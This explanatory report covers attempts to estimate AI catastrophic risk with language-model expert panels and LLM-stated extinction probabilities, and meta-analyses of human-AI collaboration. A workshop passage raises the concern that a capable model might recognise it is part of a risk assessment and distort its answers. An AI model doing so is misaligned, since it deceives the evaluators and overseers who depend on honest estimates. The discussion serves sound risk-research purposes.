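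For estimates of 1% and 0.1%, *n* is about 1,960 questions. Even then, the difference would reach statistical significance only about half the time. The table applies the formula to the disagreements above, assuming that the higher estimate is correct.

| Disagreement | Average cost of the lower estimate | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% against 0.12% (AI catastrophe, worried and sceptical groups) | 0.0395 | 65 |
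| 20% against 9% (catastrophe, experts and superforecasters) | 0.0121 | 210 |
| 6% against 1% (extinction, experts and superforecasters) | 0.0025 | 360 |
| 1.5% against 0.3% (yearly epidemic risk with and without new AI abilities) | 0.00014 | 1,640 |
| 1% against 0.1% | 0.000081 | 1,960 |

If one of the two estimates must be right, researchers could test them more quickly by counting events. Among 300 questions with a 1% chance each, at least two events would happen about 80% of the time, compared with 4% of the time if the chance were 0.1%. But the question of extinction by 2100 will have only one outcome. Questions about different disasters are also not independent, since one war could cause both a famine and an epidemic.

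A century without an AI catastrophe would do little to settle the argument about AI. The sceptical group gave that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the worried group 80%, so it would shift the odds towards the sceptics by a factor of only 1.25. A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the worried group's view, but it would come too late to be useful.

The Forecasting Research Institute is testing a substitute, scoring people on how well they predict other participants' forecasts. In the tournament, the people who were best at this gave lower estimates of every risk. The method rewards knowing what others believe, and people who know that may or may not judge the risks more accurately. It would be a particularly poor test of a language model, because a model learns from what people have written.

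### Language models in place of experts

Another approach is to split a risk into smaller quantities, some of which researchers can check. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do this for criminals who use AI, drawing on methods from the nuclear industry. They calculate the expected damage from one type of attack as

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

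They first estimate these quantities without AI, then ask how each would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular cybersecurity task, and repeat this for harder tasks.

Modeling risks quantitatively takes many estimates. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each expert had to give 50 estimates for a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, all with a range and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. Murray and colleagues had eight more types of attack to model, so they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest, which answered in the role of five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

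The researchers tested once whether an expert could catch bad numbers in this way. They altered three of the twelve probabilities that a reviewer was due to check, along with the reasons given for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. The reviewer did better than the doctors who received planted errors from a chatbot, but the test involved only one person and three errors, and the unaltered numbers described attacks without AI, which experts know from experience.

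### How closely the models agreed with people

The nine human experts and the simulated ones both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. When estimating the chance that each step of an attack would succeed, the simulated experts were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

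These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If three estimates are each 50% too low, their product is one-eighth of the correct value. For the whole scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues accept that the simulated totals may be systematically too low, which would affect the eight scenarios that no human panel estimated. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

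The simulated experts were sometimes inconsistent, giving a lower risk for a more capable AI even though they had been told it could do everything the weaker one could. People also made mistakes. One gave an estimate that was a third of the risk without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested the idea more widely. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, asks experts for estimates and reasons, shows them an anonymous summary of the group's answers and lets them revise. A study usually takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz used five AI panellists with different roles and an AI mediator.

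Their AI panels did well on a task with known answers. The researchers hid one AI system's success rate on a cybersecurity test and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' results. The best models' estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Using the other systems' average as the estimate gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points. Most of the panels' accuracy disappeared when the researchers removed the systems' names.

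Predicting a test score from similar scores is much easier than estimating how many criminals will take up a new tool. On one of the three tests, errors were largest when the hidden system was better than every system the panel had seen. Estimating a new danger from AI would require that sort of extrapolation.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with two groups of cybersecurity experts who, in an earlier study, had estimated how likely attackers would be to develop working malware with AI help. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first group's by 5.0 points on average, and the two groups differed from each other by 16.6 points. GPT-5.1 must therefore have differed from the second group by at least 11.6 points on average, and nobody knows which group was right. Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the first group by 12.8 points and generally gave higher risk estimates.

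The panels' estimates differed most on distant and open-ended questions. The AI panels estimated that melting ice sheets would raise the sea by about 65 millimetres by 2050 in a scenario of strong warming, while the human experts estimated 120. For 2300, the two AI panels' estimates differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

Giving the panellists different roles added little variety. Two roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, and by only 0.5 after the mediator circulated its summary. Two models playing the same role differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. A panel of five roles played by one model is therefore close to a single expert answering five times, and its close agreement is not evidence that the answer is right. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by comparing different models, or by how much the panellists differ before they see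 the summary.

Comparing the AI estimates with human ones revealed a mistake that the researchers might otherwise have missed. Both AI panels estimated ransom payments well below the human figures. According to the briefing, 30% of victims paid and the average payment was $550,000. The question was about victims who paid, but most of the AI panellists had multiplied the two numbers, which gives the average over all victims. After the researchers clarified the wording, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median.

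### Concerns at the 2026 workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and policy. Some participants had doubts about simulated experts, but many were keen to test them because few people understand both AI and a field such as virology. Malcolm Murray, who led the cyber risk studies, co-wrote the paper, so the criticisms come partly from people who use the method.

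Their most distinctive concern is circularity. If language models estimate the danger from language models, the models making the estimates share the weaknesses of the models being assessed. A more capable model might also recognise that it is taking part in a risk assessment and distort its answers. Researchers usually detect bias by comparing estimates with known results, but none exist for catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model is meant to help people avoid the events that would confirm its estimates.

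Other problems affect human panels too. A risk model covers only the scenarios that somebody thought of, so its total estimate is better read as a minimum. Such an estimate works for comparing two safety measures but not for deciding that an AI is safe enough to release. Many risk models also treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it as well.

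Researchers can still check parts of a model. For example, they could use it to predict the result of an experiment that gives novice hackers an AI system, then run the experiment. Murray and colleagues want to register such predictions in advance. The experiment would test the model's estimate of how much AI adds to an attacker's skill, but not its estimate of how many attackers there will be.

### 241 models and a risk of 10%

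In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (November 2026) asked language models directly about the largest of these risks. The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. AI researchers had already answered the same question, word for word, in a survey.

| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
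|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The narrow range of the models' answers may not show a consensus, even though the models came from 33 developers. The survey and discussion of it may have been in their training data, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how companies train their models to behave.

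Two other results fit this reading. Newer models gave about the same estimate as older ones, although AI had become far more capable. A forecaster following events could have kept the same estimate after deciding that the good and bad news cancelled out, but repeating a familiar figure would produce the same result. Models that reasoned for longer also gave about the same estimate, though they allowed for worse outcomes.

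More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher risk estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. This pattern is harder to explain as models repeating published estimates. The more expensive models may better understand what AI can do, but they may also have absorbed more of what worried people have written, or been trained differently. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

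Until someone runs that test, the 241 answers should be treated as very few independent opinions. If their errors were as closely correlated as those of the three models in the earlier forecasting study, 241 models would be about as informative as 1.3 independent forecasters. The 10% figure could also reinforce itself. If experts consult chatbots before they answer the next survey, and developers train later models on the results, people and AI will agree more even without new evidence about the risk.

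### The case for using more AI

The strongest arguments for relying more on AI are that it is fast and saves experts' time. Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates, and one scenario can take scarce experts up to a month of part-time work. Without AI, many risks would get no estimate, or one that nobody updates. The biology survey shows how quickly an expert panel's assumptions can go out of date. Lorenz and Fritz updated GPT-5.1's estimates of sea-level rise without reconvening a panel. They added observations of the ice sheets from after 2018 to the briefing, and the estimates fell by 11% to 28%.

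AI is also good at ordinary forecasting. It has probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, and it has won the Metaculus Cup. People have a poor record of forecasting AI progress. The superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so that July.

An AI panel can also be more consistent than a human one, in that an analyst can change one assumption and see how the estimate changes. An explicit number is useful for this even if it is wrong. Murray and colleagues publish their numbers so that critics can say exactly which ones they dispute. Critics can't do this when a report calls a risk "significant".

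### Questions on which good forecasters get no practice

Skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to questions about catastrophe, because these are usually conditional, causal or about the distant future. AI has done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the biology survey's main question was conditional. It asked how likely an epidemic would be if models gained certain abilities.

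Policymakers usually want to know how much of the risk the AI ability would cause, which is even harder to estimate. A world in which AI matches virologists may also have cheaper laboratory equipment and more people who know how to use it, so an expert could reasonably give a higher risk for that world even if AI contributed little. Restricting the AI would then prevent less harm than the jump from 0.3% to 1.5% suggests. No outcome could show whether the AI or these other changes raised the risk, because nobody will see the same year both with and without the AI.

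Forecasters improve by learning when they were wrong, but people and AI both lack that feedback on global catastrophic risks. The Metaculus Cup uses short-range questions, so winning it does not show how well an AI would do on a question about 2100. Similarly, the superforecasters' accuracy on 38 near-term questions did not show whose view of extinction risk was right.

Interests can also affect the estimates. A developer that trains a model to sound reassuring, or to take AI risk seriously, will shape the model's estimates. Experts at organisations that study catastrophic risk have a stake too, because their organisations depend on donors who consider it important. Jackson and colleagues argue that an organisation that helps a developer build its risk model should not also audit it. Using several companies' models would reduce the influence of any one developer, but not the influence of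 an assumption the models all learned from the same texts.

These results suggest a sensible way to divide the work between people and AI. AI could estimate the many chances of success for which its estimates have closely tracked those of human experts. People could concentrate on the number of attackers and the size of the harm, where disagreements are largest. They should also estimate a random sample of the other quantities before seeing the AI's figures, which might reveal gaps like the one over ransom payments. No study has tested this arrangement.

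### Accuracy and accountability

People may belong in these decisions because they improve the estimates, or because someone must be accountable for how the estimates are used. The first reason depends on evidence, which could change. If AI panels came to predict the results of hacking experiments better than human experts, there would be little reason to have people revise the estimates.

The argument from accountability would still hold. A regulator who stops a company from releasing a model has to justify the decision to the company and perhaps to a court. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is also a value judgement, which no forecast can provide. Jackson and colleagues add that officials and the public may distrust an automated estimate even when it is as good as a human one, because human experts have established standing.

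On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office published the call as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham also wants an international agreement that covers independent checks and the disclosure of risks. A demand for permanent control makes sense as a claim about who should hold power and take responsibility. It cannot rest on accuracy, since nobody can promise that people will always judge better than AI.

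Accountability means little if the responsible person cannot question the estimate. AI panels help by leaving a written record of every reason and revision, but that record may not explain the number. Lorenz and Fritz sorted the reasons given by human and AI panellists into 11 types, which explained only about 2% of the variation in estimates that remained after accounting for the panel and the question. An official who reads a convincing rationale may therefore learn little about why the figure is 1.5% rather than 0.3%. The official would learn more by changing an assumption and rerunning the panel, or by asking a human expert who has not seen the AI's answer.

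## What pooled studies show about when combinations win

Experiments on joint judgement can produce opposite results because their tasks, participants and AI systems differ. Pooling many of them gives an average effect and helps show which conditions change it.

### The average result

The best-known meta-analysis of joint human–AI work is Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), the source of the bird and hotel-review examples. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that scored people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These gave 370 effect sizes, one for each comparison.

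To put accuracy, errors and quality ratings on one scale, the researchers converted each result into Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
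| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |

The average experiment therefore showed augmentation but not synergy. On a test where individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points below the better of the human or the AI working alone.

The average is a poor guide to any particular case, because chance explains only about 2% of the variation between results and the rest comes from real differences between experiments. On decision tasks scored by accuracy, people working with AI beat both the people alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues note that an organisation may still want a person involved to prevent rare but very serious errors, which average accuracy hardly reflects.

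### Who is stronger alone

The clearest pattern concerned which partner did better alone.

| Stronger partner | Effect sizes | Combination against the stronger partner | Combination against people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| AI | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |

In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task than the AI are also better at knowing when to trust it.

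People tend to keep their first answers, which could produce part of the pattern without any such skill. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the pair scored less than the AI alone at the switching rates measured in the ten advice-giving datasets. If the doctor instead scores 85 and the AI 80, then at the same rates the doctor gains 3.4 right answers by switching and loses 3.0, so the pair scores 85.4, slightly more than either alone.

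The same habits lead to a loss in one case and a gain in the other. But a gain of 0.4 points is much smaller than the nine points on the bird photographs, so the people in the bird experiment must also have chosen well when to trust the AI. The researchers had helped some of them by describing how accurate it was on each type of image.

Adding AI improved people's performance most when the AI was better at the task than they were, but in those cases the AI alone would have done better than the combination.

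### Decisions and creative work

Combinations showed a loss on decision tasks, in which people choose between options or give a number (*g* = −0.27), and a gain on creation tasks, which ask for open-ended work such as a text or an image (*g* = +0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The gain on creation tasks could still be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero (−0.09 to 0.48).

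Vaccaro and colleagues think creative tasks leave more room to divide the work, because a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in routine detail. In most decision tasks, the person and the AI each make the whole decision.

Another possible reason is that people were still better than AI at creative work. On creation tasks, the combination beat AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by 0.52, which implies that people were the stronger partner. On decision tasks, it beat AI alone by 0.22 and people alone by 0.65, which implies that AI was the stronger partner. The advantage of creative work may therefore shrink as AI gets better at it.

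A later meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), gives some support to this. It pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that people with AI produced more creative work than people without it. It did not include a comparison with AI alone, but it notes that recent studies with that comparison found no significant gain from adding people to AI-generated content. People with AI also produced much less varied ideas (*g* = −0.86), which rating each person's work separately would not reveal.

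### Old experiments and missing ones

The search ended seven months after the launch of ChatGPT, so most of the AI systems were classifiers and other predictive models, and 65 of the effect sizes came from simulated AI. Combinations may still win wherever people are stronger than the AI, but AI has since overtaken people on many tasks, so a combination that beat both the person and the AI in 2022 could now do worse than the AI alone.

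The results appeared to improve with time, from a *g* of −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a potential sign of progress in designing human–AI systems. But the AI's lead over people also shrank, from roughly 0.85 to 0.14, estimated from the difference between the combination's average effects against people alone and against AI alone. Researchers may instead have moved to tasks on which the AI was less dominant.

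Publication bias could also distort the averages. Small experiments vary most by chance, so if researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, the published small experiments will tend to show unusually large gains. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern when they compared combinations with people alone, so the true gain is probably smaller than 0.64. They did not find it when they compared combinations with the better partner.

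They argue that publication bias is unlikely to explain a negative average, because journals would prefer to publish successes. This is reasonable, although journals can also be drawn to surprising failures. The choice of tasks may matter more, since those that are easy to run in a laboratory may not resemble the work that organisations share with AI.

### Pooled results for generative AI

In October 2026 Vaccaro and colleagues published *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI and updates itself as new papers appear. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review.

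People with generative AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This loss may not have grown since the 2024 result, because its interval overlaps with the 2024 one. It shrinks to −0.20 when the most outlying experiments are excluded.

The loss is estimated from the few effect sizes reported with an AI-alone score, which came from 54 experiments. Experiments that measure the AI alone may use different kinds of task from those that don't, so the result may not hold for the other experiments. The gain over people alone again looks inflated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains.

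AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. A model from another company checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers checked similar samples themselves. They warn that models from different companies may make the same mistakes, which also happened in the tests of AI reviewers.

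Pooled medical studies lead to similar conclusions. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone in studies that tested both. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies of cancer scans. With AI, clinicians' sensitivity rose from 66% to 79% and their specificity from 82% to 87%, but the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

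### Dividing the work

*AutoAnalysis* found that dividing the labour between people and AI was associated with larger gains over people alone and better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because they examined many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons. The finding is consistent with the chest X-ray study, in which the best allocation sent most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it.

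The 2024 meta-analysis had only three experiments in which researchers had divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be due to chance. The three show how much depends on the way the work is divided:

- An image classifier kept the images on which it expected to be more confident than a person and sent the rest to people, a form of confidence-based routing. The combination was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
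- Physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI.
- An AI drafted summaries of posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves, though above the AI's 4.7.

In the last experiment, the AI did the part that people did better. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* reports Malone's advice that organisations redesign the whole process instead of just dividing up the existing steps.

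### Whether people had a chance to learn

The experiments may also underestimate what people and AI can achieve together, because participants rarely find out when the AI is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument after re-examining all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in a single session without practice, and only 10 of the 74 studies told them the right answers.

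| Average *g* against the better partner | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Explanations may help only after people have learned which kinds accompany wrong answers. Without feedback, an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as happened in the melanoma experiment. In studies where the AI gave no explanation, feedback made no clear difference.

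The evidence for this is tentative. The +0.30 figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. No study randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues found that the direction of the effect held when they accounted for each of the other features in turn, but they call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

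Learning to rely on a better AI should bring a human-AI pair's score closer to the AI's, but to beat the AI, people must also learn which cases it gets wrong. In three studies with data on each case, participants followed the stronger AI more closely over time, provided they had useful clues to its reliability.

Practice can also improve people's own skill until they no longer need the help. The fact-checkers at Google DeepMind became more accurate when working without AI, and the AI's evidence then stopped helping them, which led Jain and colleagues to call complementarity "a moving target". Each new model may also fail on different cases from the last one, which would make some of what people have learned out of date.

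Feedback in ordinary work is slower and less complete than in an experiment. A radiologist may wait two years to learn of a missed cancer. Even immediate feedback did not correct the doctors who treated fictitious patients.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Another approach avoids asking people to weigh advice. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the tie-breaking method that beat advice-giving in the ten datasets. In this method, a second person settles any disagreement between the first person and the AI.

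The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person is too. If each person is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, the accuracy is

*pm* + *p*(1 − *m*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*mp*

If each person is right 80% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time, the method is right in 0.680 + 0.096 + 0.136 = 91.2% of cases. The first person and the AI disagree in 0.12 + 0.17 = 29% of cases, so the method uses 1.29 human judgements per case. A majority vote among three people, with the third consulted only to break a tie, would be right 89.6% of the time and use 2.32 judgements per case.

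### How shared errors remove the gain

In practice, people and AI often find the same cases difficult, and two people usually overlap even more. Berger and colleagues extend the formula to account for this overlap using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges who always agree.

The table compares a case with independent errors to one in which kappa is 0.3 between the first person and the AI and 0.5 between the two people. Each person's accuracy, and the AI's, is the same in both cases.

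| Out of 10,000 cases | Independent errors: cases | Final answer right | Shared errors: cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 6,800 | 6,800 | 7,235 | 7,235 |
| Only the person right | 1,200 | 960 | 765 | 689 |
| Only the AI right | 1,700 | 1,360 | 1,265 | 506 |
| Both wrong | 300 | 0 | 735 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,120 | 10,000 | 8,430 |

When the two people tend to make the same errors, the method's accuracy falls from 91.2% to 84.3%, just below the AI's 85%. The biggest loss is in cases where the AI is right and the first person is wrong. The second person often makes the same mistake, so the two outvote the AI in 60% of these cases.

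Accuracy falls more here when the two people make similar errors than when the first person and the AI do. It would be 85.6% if only the two people's errors were related, and 88.6% if only the first person's and the AI's were. An organisation could therefore benefit from choosing a second judge with different training or information from the first.

### Results on medical and forecasting data

Berger and colleagues tested the method on six existing datasets by combining answers that people had already given separately. They compared it with a majority vote among three people.

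| Dataset | Cases | People | Gain over three people's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer, images taken with a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 | 10.4 points |
| Skin cancer, other photographs | 100 | 145 | 8.5 points |
| Fake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 points |
| Rearrest within two years | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 points |
| Geopolitical forecasts, Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | 10.4 points |
| Forecasts from ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | 4.5 points |

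The method also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements, and it beat votes among as many as 15 people. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets, so it never achieved synergy. In five of the six, people's answers resembled each other's more than they resembled the AI's, and the formula that includes shared errors correctly predicted that the method's accuracy would fall between that of the human vote and that of the AI.

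The forecasting results do not apply to the best forecasters, because the people in both datasets were recruited from the general public. The AI in the ForecastBench comparison was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Berger and colleagues also turned each probability into a yes or a no, so a forecast of 51% counted the same as one of 99%. This discards information about confidence, which helped neuroscientists and language models combine their answers.

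The method makes most sense where the law or professional rules require a person to approve every decision, since at least one person always supports the final answer. In breast screening, for example, the AI could replace the second reader, and another radiologist would read the mammogram only if the first one and the AI disagreed.

An organisation can also choose which errors to reduce by adjusting how readily the AI flags a case. If the AI flags every case, a case counts as positive when either person flags it, which catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. If the AI flags none, both people must flag a case for it to count as positive. On every dataset, at least one setting between these extremes produced fewer missed cases and fewer false alarms than the three-person vote, though the AI alone could do even better.
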